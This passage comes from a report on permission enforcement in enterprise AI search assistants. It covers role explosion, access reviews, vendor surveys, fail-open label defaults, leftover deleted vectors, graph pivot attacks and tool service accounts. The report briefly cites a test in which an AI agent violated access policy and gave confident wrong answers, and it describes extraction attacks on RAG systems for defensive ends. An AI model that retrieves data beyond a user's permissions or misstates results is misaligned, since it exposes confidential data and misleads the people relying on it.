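| Remove leavers | Someone's employment or contract ends | A former colleague's account can still search |
| Approve exceptions | Someone needs a file outside their groups | People wait, or find another way to get the file |

Removing access for people who leave the company is the easiest change to automate because the personnel department has to record their departure anyway. *The Role-Based Access Control System of a European Bank* (Schaad, Moffett and Jacob, 2001) describes how Dresdner Bank copied job data from its personnel database into its access system every night, so people who left lost their roles. However, the personnel database didn't include consultants, temporary staff and freelancers, who numbered in the hundreds at any time. The access team registered them by hand and usually kept their deactivated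 accounts for the next project. The example company's 20 contractors could be missed in the same way, although their access is the most important for the filter to get right.

Permissions are harder to manage when people change jobs, because someone has to decide which of their old ones they no longer need. Sinclair, Smith and colleagues, in *Information Risk in Financial Institutions* (2007), studied several banks and spent three weeks with the security group of one investment bank. In one of its business groups, with 3,000 people, the organisational structure changed 1,000 times in a few months. In another, 158 people changed positions within weeks. The researchers also heard of data stores where 50–90% of the people with access still had old, unneeded permissions. New staff often started with too much access, because departments asked IT to copy the permissions of whichever colleague had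 the most.

An assistant's search index adds to the work of maintaining permissions. Microsoft's *Propagating SharePoint Document Permissions to AI Search and RAG Pipelines* (2026) describes a customer project in which the indexing program could read a SharePoint site only after an administrator approved it. Approving sites individually limits the damage if someone takes over the program, but an administrator has to make a decision for each one. The team also had to schedule repeated indexing runs and agree with the customer on how long an outdated permission could remain in the index.

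### How roles multiply

Among n groups, the number of pairs that might need an information barrier is

n(n − 1) / 2.

The example company's seven departments make 21 pairs, and an eighth would add seven more. Only three of the 21 have a barrier, between Sales and each of Finance, Legal and HR. One Purview policy can block a segment from several others, so the company doesn't need a policy for every pair. But somebody has to decide whether each pair needs a barrier, and review that decision when the departments' work changes.

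Projects that involve several departments increase the number of groups. A group filter admits a user who belongs to any group on the ACL, so a file for everyone in Finance and everyone on a project needs only those two groups. A file for only the Finance people on that project needs a third group. With ten projects and seven departments, the company could need up to 70 such groups in addition to the original 17.

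Franqueira and Wieringa (2012), in *Role-Based Access Control in Retrospect*, trace role explosion to people who have the same job but need different permissions. A bank teller on probation may be allowed to do less than an experienced one, and a doctor should be able to open only their own patients' records. If each variation becomes a role, a company can end up with more roles than users.

Sinclair and colleagues found signs of this in practice. A large retail bank had just spent two years creating 11,000 roles to control access to nearly 22,000 applications. At another firm, a team estimated that existing applications would produce far more simple roles than the firm had employees. The researchers also considered a business unit that divides its accounts into two sets and puts a barrier between them. One role might then become three, for people who had worked with the first set, the second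 set, or neither.

Role explosion isn't inevitable, though. Dresdner Bank defined a role as a combination of one of 65 official positions and one of 368 job functions, which makes 23,920 possible roles. It used only about 1,300 for 40,000 users, partly because many combinations, such as a secretary on the board, didn't exist. The bank also left location out of its roles, and applications that needed a user's branch checked it separately. Including the bank's 1,459 branches could have produced up to 1.9 million combinations. However, the small number of roles made permissions coarse. For example, the system couldn't limit an employee to signing contracts below a certain value.

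The difference between the banks therefore seems to depend largely on how detailed each one tried to make its roles and how many applications the roles covered. Dresdner Bank's system served just over 60 applications.

Some textbook examples exaggerate how many roles an organization needs. Open Measure's *Role Explosion (Dictionary Entry)* quotes one about a university with 10,000 students and 100 courses, where each student may see only the material for their own courses. In the worst case, according to the example, the university would need a role for every student. That is true only if each student can have just one role. If students can belong to several groups, 100 groups are enough, one per course. But if each student takes five courses, the university still has to keep 50,000 group memberships up to date.

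Deleting unnecessary roles helps a little. In *IAM Role Diet*, Moratore, Barbaro and Zhauniarovich (2025) analysed the roles of an organisation with more than 60,000 employees. They looked for roles with no users or no permissions, roles with only one user or one permission, and roles with the same users or the same permissions as another role. Merging the roles in the last group would have removed about 10% of the total. In a test with artificial data, their program took 2.27 seconds to find the roles with identical users among 10,000 roles. An administrator still has to approve each change, because some unusual roles are legitimate. For example, a role with one member may belong to the chief executive.

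### What each remedy moves elsewhere

Companies have better ways to reduce the number of rules than merging roles one by one, but each of them creates work for somebody else:

| Remedy | Work it saves | Work it creates |
|---|---|---|
| Nested groups | Listing every small group on every shared file | Keeping track of what each group inherits |
| Attribute rules | Maintaining a role for each combination of circumstances | Keeping personnel and training records correct |
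| Relationship-based permissions | Updating every file when a folder's readers change | Copying folder and sharing changes into the permission service |
| Automated access reviews | Compiling lists of permissions and chasing reviewers | Deciding whether each permission is still needed |

Nested groups keep ACLs short, as with the contractor handbook. But if an administrator adds Contractors to a group called Project Partners, all 20 contractors can read every file open to Project Partners, although no file's ACL has changed. Inheritance also doesn't always match how people work. Franqueira and Wieringa give the example of a project manager who would normally inherit a programmer's permissions but may lack the technical skill to change live software safely.

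A single attribute rule could replace the 20 roles otherwise needed to cover contractors' sites and safety training. But such rules give correct decisions only if the attributes are accurate, as Kern (2026) notes in *Contributions to Data Quality in IAM*, a dissertation on identity and access management. If the training office takes a week to record that an electrician has finished safety training, the electrician's assistant can't find the safety plan during that week. A personnel clerk who corrects somebody's department may also change what that person's assistant can retrieve, perhaps without knowing it.

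Relationship-based permissions depend on connections between people, folders and documents. OpenFGA stores facts such as "Beth may view the engineering folder" and "the design document is in the engineering folder", and infers that Beth may view the design document. Giving a new group access to a folder of 3,000 files requires adding one fact instead of updating 12,000 index records. However, if the files are in SharePoint or Google Drive, another program has to copy every relevant change into OpenFGA. The company also has to decide which relationships give access. If employees choose folders for convenience, a file's folder may not reliably indicate who should read it.

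Automated access reviews help people find incorrect rules, but they don't reduce the number of rules. Microsoft lists site access reviews, confirmation by site owners and rules on site ownership among its 2026 tools for managing SharePoint. Software can choose the sites, send the questions and remind people who don't reply, but a person still has to judge whether a salesperson needs a folder. Kern writes that access reviews take a lot of effort and have limited effect because there are too many permissions to check, reviewers often don't know enough about them, some cases are exceptional, and people make mistakes.

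In the review that Sinclair and colleagues observed, the bank first asked employees to give up access they didn't need, and they gave up 15% of their applications. Their managers then checked the rest. Most employees lost 30–50% of their permissions, but many lost access they needed. Some hadn't recognised a permission from its description, and others didn't know that one application depended on another. The bank couldn't tell how much the risk had fallen, because a count of permissions doesn't show how dangerous each one was.

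### What companies report

Two 2026 surveys suggest that many companies using Microsoft 365 are behind with this work, though both sponsors sell software that would help them catch up. Between May and July, the research firm Censuswide surveyed 327 IT and security decision-makers for Syskit, which sells tools for managing Microsoft 365. All worked at US or UK organisations with at least 500 employees. *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* (Poireault, 2026) reports that 43% had completed a thorough review of permissions before deploying AI tools, and 41% left SharePoint sites open to all staff. Only 4% could give an outside auditor a full access report within an hour, and 55% would need at least a day.

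Syskit's *State of M365 governance report 2026* (2026) describes a "confidence gap" between what companies believe and what they admit. In its main example, 91% were confident that AI would show users only content they were authorised to see, yet 58% said that confidential content was open to departments that shouldn't see it. Both can be true if the permissions give people too much access. A better sign of trouble is that only 16% of the organisations had a data ownership system that worked in practice. Without an owner, nobody can say with authority who should read a file, and the people who manage permissions can't investigate every case, since half of the organisations had only one or two people doing that job.

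CoreView, which sells software for managing Microsoft 365, surveyed 279 IT, security and compliance leaders at organisations with at least 1,000 employees, 86% of them in the United States. It found that 66% had delayed or cancelled a Copilot deployment because of concerns about the data it could expose (CoreView, 2026). The figure combines delays with cancellations, so it doesn't show how many companies gave up on Copilot.

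CoreView also found that 63% of organisations neglected access reviews because they took too long. Its summary says that these organisations "skip" reviews, but its press release, *Two-thirds of enterprises delay Microsoft Copilot* (2026), says only that they "defer or limit" them. The press release also reports that 46% had difficulty getting employees to complete reviews, and in it the chief executive presents CoreView's own SharePoint product as the answer.

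If the respondents were typical, chance alone would shift most of these percentages by only about five or six points. A bigger concern is that the sponsors chose the questions, the respondents assessed their own organisations, and people who agree to answer a survey about permission problems may worry about them more than others do. Another vendor reports a similar result. According to Manchester Times' *Nearly 1 in 3 Organizations Report AI-Driven Data Exposure Incidents*, 51% of the organisations ShareGate surveyed had completed an organisation-wide review since turning on Microsoft's AI tools. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, but all three companies have the same commercial interest.

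No independent survey appears to cover the same questions. The academic studies used better evidence, such as real permission data and direct observation, but they cover only a few large organisations and mostly predate AI assistants. Some researchers also have ties to the industry, including two of the three who wrote *IAM Role Diet*, who worked at ING Bank. An independent team could settle the main question by sampling files from a range of companies, asking the files' owners who should have access, and comparing the answers with the ACLs.

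### Access requests and workarounds

Companies can make permissions safer by closing new sites and files to everyone outside a small group by default, but employees then have to ask for more access. If each of the example company's 1,000 people made one request a month and each request took five minutes to decide, approvers would spend 83 hours a month on them, about half of one person's working time. Busy approvers may also agree without checking. Sinclair and colleagues describe IT departments falling into the "natural trap" of granting whatever people ask for when no manager can approve the request.

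Franqueira and Wieringa write that people with too few permissions are less productive and may work around the controls, which creates security risks. For example, an employee who can't get access to a file quickly might have a colleague copy it to an open site, where everyone's assistant can find it.

Suppose everyone in the example company can read 500 Finance files, and Finance then restricts them to its own 50 people. If each person's access to a file counts as one permission, the total falls from 500,000 to 25,000. If Finance staff then copy ten of the files to a company-wide site because colleagues keep asking for them, the total rises to 34,500. If Finance had instead given ten budget holders from other departments access to all 500 files, the total would have been 30,000. The slightly more generous rule would give less access overall than a strict one that people evade. This assumes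 that the ten budget holders were the people asking, and that the files they needed were no more sensitive than the rest.

The evidence for such workarounds is mostly indirect. One large bank told Sinclair and colleagues that much of its important data was in Excel spreadsheets rather than in its secure systems, but employees may have found spreadsheets easier to use. Syskit's figure for open sites doesn't show why people opened them. Nobody seems to have measured how often employees copy restricted files to open places, or whether stricter defaults make this more common.

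Temporary exceptions would remove one reason for workarounds. Franqueira and Wieringa point out that role-based systems can only allow or deny access, which suits neither emergencies nor temporary duties. At Dresdner Bank, an employee covering for a sick colleague could receive the colleague's whole role in addition to their own, because the system couldn't hand over part of a role. OpenFGA lets a company set an expiry date on access to a document. An expiry date on group membership would have removed the Finance executive from the Sales group automatically when her temporary work there ended. But somebody has to choose the date, and if it is too early, the employee has to request access again.

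### Cleaning up first or detecting problems later

Many companies in the CoreView survey delayed Copilot, which suggests they wanted to correct their permissions first. Syskit's chief executive, Toni Frankola, told Poireault that reviewing permissions had become the "deciding factor" in whether an AI deployment is safe. But a full review of the example company's 100,000 documents, at a minute each, would take one person 1,667 hours, about a working year. By then, many of the early decisions would be out of date, and the company would have gone a year without the assistant.

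Other vendors support the advice of Zenity co-founder Bargury to concentrate on detection and fast reaction. In Digital IT News' *Netwrix Data and Identity Report Reveals Gaps in AI Security Readiness* (2026), Netwrix chief executive Grady Summers says that AI uses data faster than people can review access to it. The Netwrix survey found that 43% of organisations where AI had greatly increased the number of identities needing access had suffered a breach in the past year, compared with 11% where AI hadn't materially changed access. However, organisations that adopt AI quickly may differ in other ways, such as size or how well they detect breaches, so these figures don't show that slow reviews caused the breaches.

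Detection has weaknesses too. When Brenda's assistant retrieves an overshared layoff plan, the log records a permitted user reading a permitted file, which looks like normal work. The software can't tell from the ACL that Brenda shouldn't have access. It could look for sensitive words or unusual behaviour instead, but it would miss some cases and flag some harmless ones. Few companies seem ready to depend on detection. In the Syskit survey, 99% had turned on Microsoft 365's activity logs, but only 27% actively reviewed them with alerts.

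The better approach is probably to correct a small part of the store before deployment and use detection for the rest. If 3,000 of the example company's documents are in sensitive folders and open to all staff, checking them would take about 50 hours. Microsoft's tools can report which files are open to everyone in the company. They also include restricted content discovery, which lets the company keep a site that nobody has checked yet out of most Copilot results and organisation-wide searches without changing its permissions. The company could then give the assistant to one department at a time and use the assistant's logs to see which files it retrieves most often for people outside the department that owns them. Reviewers could start with those files, investigating each incident and correcting the ACL so that the next person who asks doesn't receive the same file.

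## How enforcement fails

Correcting a file's access-control list (ACL) protects the file only if the assistant's search picks up the correction. The indexing program has to copy the new permissions, the search engine has to check them, and every other route to the same information needs an equivalent check. Any of these steps can fail even when the company's permissions are all correct.

### Missing and wrong labels

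A chunk can enter the index without a permission label if the indexing program can't read the permissions of a newly connected source, or if an update stops halfway. The search then either shows the chunk by default (fail-open) or hides it (fail-closed). The plain group filter fails closed, because an empty list of groups can't match any user's groups. It becomes fail-open if a developer adds a rule that chunks without a list are public, perhaps to keep an old wiki searchable.

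Liu and colleagues compared the two defaults in a test store of 192 documents from Wikipedia and scientific papers, using four small open models. The ranges cover the four models, and the score in the last column measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer:

| Labels | Forbidden documents that passed the filter | Forbidden documents copied word for word | Score on ordinary questions |
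|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 0% | 0% | 0.250–0.369 |
| 12.5% missing, fail-open | 12.5% | 9.4–12.5% | 0.252–0.369 |
| 12.5% missing, fail-closed | 0% | 0% | 0.226–0.349 |
| Some wrong | 12.5% | 0–12.5% | 0.241–0.350 |

Under fail-open, the models copied passages of at least 20 tokens from three quarters or more of the forbidden documents that got through. Fail-closed stopped the copying and lowered the score by about 0.02, or roughly 5–10%. The loss might be greater in a company, because a model can answer some questions about Wikipedia articles from its training but has not been trained on the company's private files.

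The right default also depends on who is asking. If 12.5% of the example company's 100,000 documents had no label, spread evenly, the effects would be:

| User | Documents they may read | Forbidden documents that fail-open adds | Permitted documents that fail-closed hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor | 2,000 | 12,250 | 250 |
| Accountant | 40,000 | 7,500 | 5,000 |
| Manager | 60,000 | 5,000 | 7,500 |

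Failing open does the most harm where access is narrowest, since a contractor could search seven times as many documents as before. Failing closed mostly inconveniences people with broad access. It also makes the fault easier to detect, because a manager who can't find a familiar file will probably complain, while a contractor who sees too much may not know it.

In a real company, missing labels probably occur in clusters. If the connection to one HR system fails to pass on permissions, every file from that system lacks a label, and failing open exposes all of them. A department could therefore have no protection even when the average is 12.5%.

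Failing closed doesn't help with wrong labels, because the filter can still read the label and can't tell that it's wrong. The fix is to compare the index with the source. If an auditor checks 300 randomly chosen documents and every label matches the file's current ACL, the true error rate is probably below 1%, since a 1% error rate would produce a clean sample only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). Even 1% would be 1,000 documents at the example company, so every document in the most sensitive folders should be checked. This check can't detect overshared files, because their labels match their ACLs.

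### Filling the gaps with a classifier

A company could also use a model to label documents automatically, but the evidence on how well models recognise confidential text without obvious markers is discouraging. *Secure Multifaceted-RAG for Enterprise* (Byun, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes the confidentiality filter mentioned earlier, a small model trained on questions from engineers in the Korean car industry. The filter was meant to stop the assistant from sending out anything sensitive when it asked an outside model for general technical background.

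The filter caught 99.01% of sensitive questions that named a project. On a mixed set of 101 sensitive questions that named a project and 90 that didn't, it caught 74.35%, missing about 49. Only one of those misses named a project, so the filter missed about 48 of the 90 questions that didn't, or more than half. A question about why engineers had to move a bracket on a door, for example, names no project but reveals a design weakness.

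A human expert did little better on the mixed set, catching 76.44%. A larger model might not help much if the question doesn't contain enough information to decide. Documents are longer than questions and often have titles, authors and folders, so they should be easier to classify. But a company that labels files this way should treat an uncertain result as a missing label and hide the file until somebody checks it.

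### Permission to read but not to quote

Some permissions let users ask about a document but not receive long quotations from it. Liu and colleagues included such documents in a test store. With no filter, the models copied at least 20 consecutive tokens from 64–89% of these documents. A permission filter with correct labels reduced this to 30–47%. The remaining copies came from documents the user was allowed to ask about, because the filter controlled access correctly but could not limit quotation.

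Adding an output check for copied text reduced the copying to zero. It also removed text from 7–17% of answers to ordinary questions, although their scores hardly changed. The test with a persistent attacker showed that the facts could still come out in other words, so a company that shares licensed reports or a client's files under such a condition can't rely on an output check to keep the substance private.

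### Old permissions in the index

Even correct labels become outdated when somebody changes a file's ACL. If readers are removed from 200 files a day and the index updates once a night, an average of about 100 files have outdated labels at any moment. Hourly updates would reduce this to about four. These averages assume that files change separately, but restricting one site could leave 3,000 files with old labels until the next update.

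Changes to group membership can take effect sooner, because the program looks up the user's groups when each question arrives. A salesperson removed from the Sales group at noon should lose access to that group's files with the next question. But some programs read the groups from the sign-in token instead of the directory, so the change doesn't take effect until the token expires.

The usual fix combines the two kinds of check described earlier. The search filters by the labels in the index, and the application then checks the few selected chunks against the source's current permissions before it builds the prompt. With 20 chunks, that is at most 20 extra checks. Few should fail, so few results are lost. Newly granted permissions still don't take effect until the index updates, but that delay only makes the results incomplete.

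### Deleted documents that remain on disk

ConfusedPilot showed that Copilot could keep using a deleted document for seconds or minutes. A deleted document's vectors can stay in storage much longer, because systems that use HNSW graphs often save time by marking a vector as deleted and leaving it in the file. *Ghost Vectors* (Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues, 2026) tested three such systems by storing 5,000 Wikipedia passages in each, then deleting 500. ChromaDB's search no longer returned the deleted passages, but the researchers read all 500 vectors directly from the index file, almost unchanged. The FAISS index they used has no delete function. Weaviate's storage grew from 52.5 to 55.4 MB after the deletion, which suggests that its vectors remained too, but the researchers couldn't extract them.

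An inversion model can sometimes turn a vector back into text. It generates a sentence, embeds it, measures how far the result is from the target vector, and revises the sentence over many rounds. Chakraborttii and colleagues recovered 25.5% of people's names and 46.4% of places from the deleted vectors of 98 Wikipedia biographies.

An attacker might have found these names in similar passages that were still live, so the researchers also tested 50 deleted passages whose names appeared nowhere else in the store. They recovered names from nine. This is convincing evidence that the names didn't come from other passages in the store, but the inversion model may have already learned about these people from the public text it was trained on. Private files are harder to recover, and the model reconstructed almost none of the wording of 100 real intensive-care notes full of doctors' shorthand. Liu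 and colleagues point out that such a result reflects a weak attacker rather than a strong defence. A model trained on similar notes could do better.

The attack needs the raw index files, so an ordinary user of the assistant can't carry it out, but a database administrator, an employee of the cloud provider or a thief with a backup could. These people could usually read the live documents too, so leftover vectors are mainly a problem for information that the company believes it has destroyed. If HR deletes a former employee's file on request, European data protection law may require the data to be gone, but it can remain in the index even when searches no longer return it. Leftover vectors also slow down searches, which must still pass through them in the graph, much as they pass through forbidden chunks. Removing them properly made searches about 4.3% faster.

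Rebuilding the index removes the vectors. Chakraborttii and colleagues propose a quicker method, which encrypts the vectors and destroys the key when somebody deletes them. The method took 2.5 milliseconds for 500 vectors, and afterwards the inversion model recovered nothing. The encrypted copy in an old backup becomes useless too, unless the backup also contains the key. But they found that an ordinary database deletion can leave the key on disk, so they recommend keeping keys in dedicated hardware.

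### Graph links that bypass the filter

Some assistants add a knowledge graph to the vector search. The graph links people, projects and companies to the documents that mention them. After the search finds a relevant chunk, the system follows these links to collect related facts, which helps with questions whose answers span several files.

When a system runs a vector search and then follows links in a graph, filtering only the vector search doesn't cover the second step. *Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG* (Thornton, 2026) describes how a chunk found by similarity can lead through a linked name into sensitive parts of the graph, a leak that doesn't exist when the system uses only vector search. The paper proposes measures of how likely such a leak is, how much it reveals, and how much worse it is than with vector search alone.

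Suppose a contractor at the example company asks about parking at a site called Northgate. The search returns a permitted page from the contractor handbook that mentions Northgate, and the graph links that name to ten other documents, including Finance's forecast. If the system follows two steps with ten links each, it reaches up to 100 documents. Since contractors may read only 2% of documents, about 98 of those would be forbidden. This can happen by accident, because any name that appears in both permitted and forbidden files creates a path between them.

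The fix is to check permission at every step, not just on the final documents, because a path through a forbidden document can itself reveal something. For example, the handbook page and a supplier's public brochure might be connected only through Legal's notes on a contract dispute. If the assistant presents the brochure as related to Northgate, the contractor learns of a connection that only Legal should know about.

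The links and descriptions in the graph need access labels too. *Exposing Privacy Risks in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) finds that graph-based systems may leak less of the original text than ordinary ones but are much more vulnerable to attacks that extract names and relationships. A sensible rule bases each label on how the system made the item. If five documents each state that a firm supplies Northgate, a user with access to at least one of them may see the link. If a model combined the five into one description, only users with access to all five should see it, following the rule for derived text in information-flow control.

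Checking every step makes the graph less useful for people with narrow access. If permissions were unrelated to the links, a contractor could follow only 0.2 of ten links on average. The checks also depend on the same labels as the rest of the search. Liu and colleagues report that defences in Thornton's study remained vulnerable when 5–10% of the labels were randomly wrong.

### Tools that run under a service account

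An assistant that can use tools may reach company data by routes other than document search, such as querying a sales database, reading a calendar or starting another agent. If each tool connects through its own service account, the group filter on document search covers only that route, and the confused deputy problem can recur in each of the others.

The number of such tools is growing quickly. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, cite a study that counted 177,436 agent tools in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect assistants to other software, created between November 2024 and February 2026. Their review of 89 sources argues that software should decide each tool call separately instead of relying on a broad credential issued when the agent starts. For each call, it should know which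 person started the task, which agents passed it on, what the person delegated, and which data the tool will touch. Authority should only shrink along this chain, so that an action is allowed only if it belongs to

rights(user) ∩ rights(task) ∩ rights(tool account).

Checking only the service account's permissions leaves out the first two terms. If the contractor asks for next year's spending on Northgate, the document search correctly hides the forecast, but a finance tool running under its own account returns the figure from the database.

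*Beyond Document Retrieval* reports a small test in which two agents answered the same 21 questions about two invented databases, asked under four roles. The direct agent translated each question into a query and ran it. The staged agent first checked the user's permission, identified the customer in question, and declined to answer if it lacked enough information. The direct agent violated the access policy on seven questions and gave eight confident wrong answers, while the staged agent did neither. On questions that both chose to answer, each was right 90% of the time, so the checks did not make those answers worse.

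The test was too small to predict how often either agent would fail in a company. It also gave both agents a ready-made interpretation of each question, whereas a real agent could misread "Northgate" as a customer and check the wrong permission. Surapani and colleagues consider enforcement at the moment of the call one of two main gaps that remain. The other is limiting what a series of permitted calls can reveal together, the problem that exposed Maria Lind's salary.

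Some tasks also have no user whose permissions the system can check. For example, an agent may write a weekly report overnight, when nobody is signed in. As with any summary written for many readers, one option is to use only documents that all of them may read.

### Memory and saved summaries

Assistants increasingly store notes about past conversations. A note might record that the user is preparing the Northgate budget and that the budget is $2 million. The note is new text with no ACL, and it stays in memory after the original file's permissions change. If the user moves out of Finance, document search stops returning the forecast, but the assistant can still get the figure from memory. The test of long-term memory described earlier shows how much restricted information can leak when nothing checks permissions on such notes.

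Saved summaries have the same weakness, and they may pass through more programs. One retrieves the sources, another writes the summary, a third stores it, and a fourth shows it to the project team. Each has to pass on the permission label. If each dropped the label 5% of the time, about 81% of summaries would still have it after four steps (0.95⁴). A filter that treats unlabelled text as public would expose the other 19%.

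A list of permitted readers stored with a summary becomes outdated when somebody changes the permissions on a source. As with cached answers, it is safer to store the IDs of the source documents and check the user's access to each one every time the summary is reused. A summary of 20 documents then needs 20 checks per reuse. The IDs also let the company delete a summary when one of its sources disappears, which isn't possible with only a list of readers.

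Failing closed causes less disruption for saved summaries than for original documents. If a summary has no record of its sources, the system can discard it and write a new one from whatever the user may read. This takes another model call and a few seconds, whereas failing closed on an original document can leave a file that nobody can find.

### Faults in the product

Enforcement can fail because of a fault in the supplier's code, even when a company has configured everything correctly. In 2026, an error caused Microsoft 365 Copilot to summarise emails labelled confidential, despite policies that should have excluded them. Such policies are separate from the ACL and can withhold material from the assistant even when the user may open it. If the policy fails, the user's own permissions will not stop the assistant from retrieving that material.

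Customers can't inspect the code, and their settings will look correct during a fault, but they can test the assistant's behaviour. An administrator could put an invented word in a labelled email and in a document that only Legal may read, then have a test account outside Legal ask the assistant about the word every day. Any answer that contains details from either item reveals a fault. A fault may affect only one folder or one kind of file, so the company needs test items in several places and should repeat the tests after each update. A daily test would find a new fault within about a day, but the assistant may already have shown restricted content to users by then.

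### Accounts that pool their answers

Several people, or one person with several accounts, can combine answers from their assistants. For example, a salesperson and an accountant who share answers can together learn everything that either department may read, and a group filter can't stop them from sharing.

Burnat (2026), in *Auditing Privacy in Multi-Tenant RAG under Account Collusion*, studies a different case, in which several accounts search the same index. The system uses the statistical method described earlier, adding noise to relevance scores, and limits how much each account can learn. The limit, ε, bounds how much one document can change the probability of any result. At ε = 1, one document can change that probability by a factor of at most about 2.7 (e¹), apart from a small allowed probability of failure, δ.

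Each account may ask n questions. To stay within ε, the system gives each question a share of

ε_q = ε / √(2n ln(1/δ)).

The shares of many questions add up roughly with the square root of their number, so k accounts asking n questions each reach

√(2kn ln(1/δ)) × ε_q = √k × ε.

Ten accounts with a limit of 1 together reach about 3.16, and fifty reach about 7.07. The factor grows from 2.7 to about 24 for ten accounts and about 1,200 for fifty, because each account receives fresh noise and averaging many noisy answers cancels much of it. Burnat confirmed the trend with attacks that tried to detect whether a particular document was in the index.

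Burnat states that, if access control works, accounts belonging to other customers learn nothing about an index they can't search, so this result doesn't show that accounts in different segments can work together to break a group filter. Outside accounts gain the same power as insiders only when something else fails, such as a misconfigured router that sends their questions to the victim's index. Where group members may open the group's files directly, they would gain little by pooling noisy answers about those files. The danger is greater in services that let people ask questions about documents they can't open.

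Burnat's proposed audit checks that the system adds the noise before choosing the top results, then reports a limit for groups of accounts up to a declared size. The audit depends on estimating how many accounts are working together, which attackers can make hard by varying their questions. Giving each employee one account and closing old ones is a simpler protection inside a company.

### How good the evidence is

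Of the 118 studies Liu and colleagues reviewed, 108 reported an improvement, nine had mixed results and one found that its defence made things worse. Among the 26 that mainly measured whether a system keeps forbidden documents out of searches or answers, 96% reported an improvement. These results are less impressive than they look because nearly all the teams tested their own defences, usually against attacks they had set up themselves.

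The attackers in these studies were also easy to resist. In 51 studies they could ask only one question, and in only 11 could they ask several and adjust each to the last reply. Follow-up questions can make a large difference. In the earlier test of an output check, the attacker had recovered only 3.3% of the hidden facts after one question but nearly half after three. Xu and colleagues found a similar imbalance in a separate selection of papers, where 31 of 64 attack studies aimed at unknown future questions or adapted their questions as they went, compared with only two of 56 defence studies.

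Rephrasing a question doesn't change a group filter's decision, so persistence helps an attacker less against a filter than against defences that judge wording. That may be why a persistent attacker recovered protected information in only 4% of the access studies, compared with 38% of the studies of copied text. An attacker would do better to look for a chunk without a label, a tool with a service account or an old summary, but most studies of filters leave these out.

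The numbers are often imprecise too. Liu and colleagues had serious concerns about the treatment of uncertainty in 72 of the 118 studies, many of which reported a single figure with no margin of error. Budigi and Sirigiri, for example, reported no leaks in 1,000 queries, which is compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 0.3%. If the example company's employees asked 10,000 questions a day, that rate could mean 30 leaks a day. A deterministic filter is likely to leak much less often than that, but this test alone can't establish it.

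Most studies used public question-and-answer collections, chiefly Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO. The most common collection of private material, emails from the failed energy company Enron, appeared in only 12 studies. The audit covers only published research up to July 2026, mostly preprints, and its label test used 192 documents with labels removed at a fixed rate. It doesn't measure how many labels are missing in real companies, which matters more to the example company's contractors than the choice between two correct filters.
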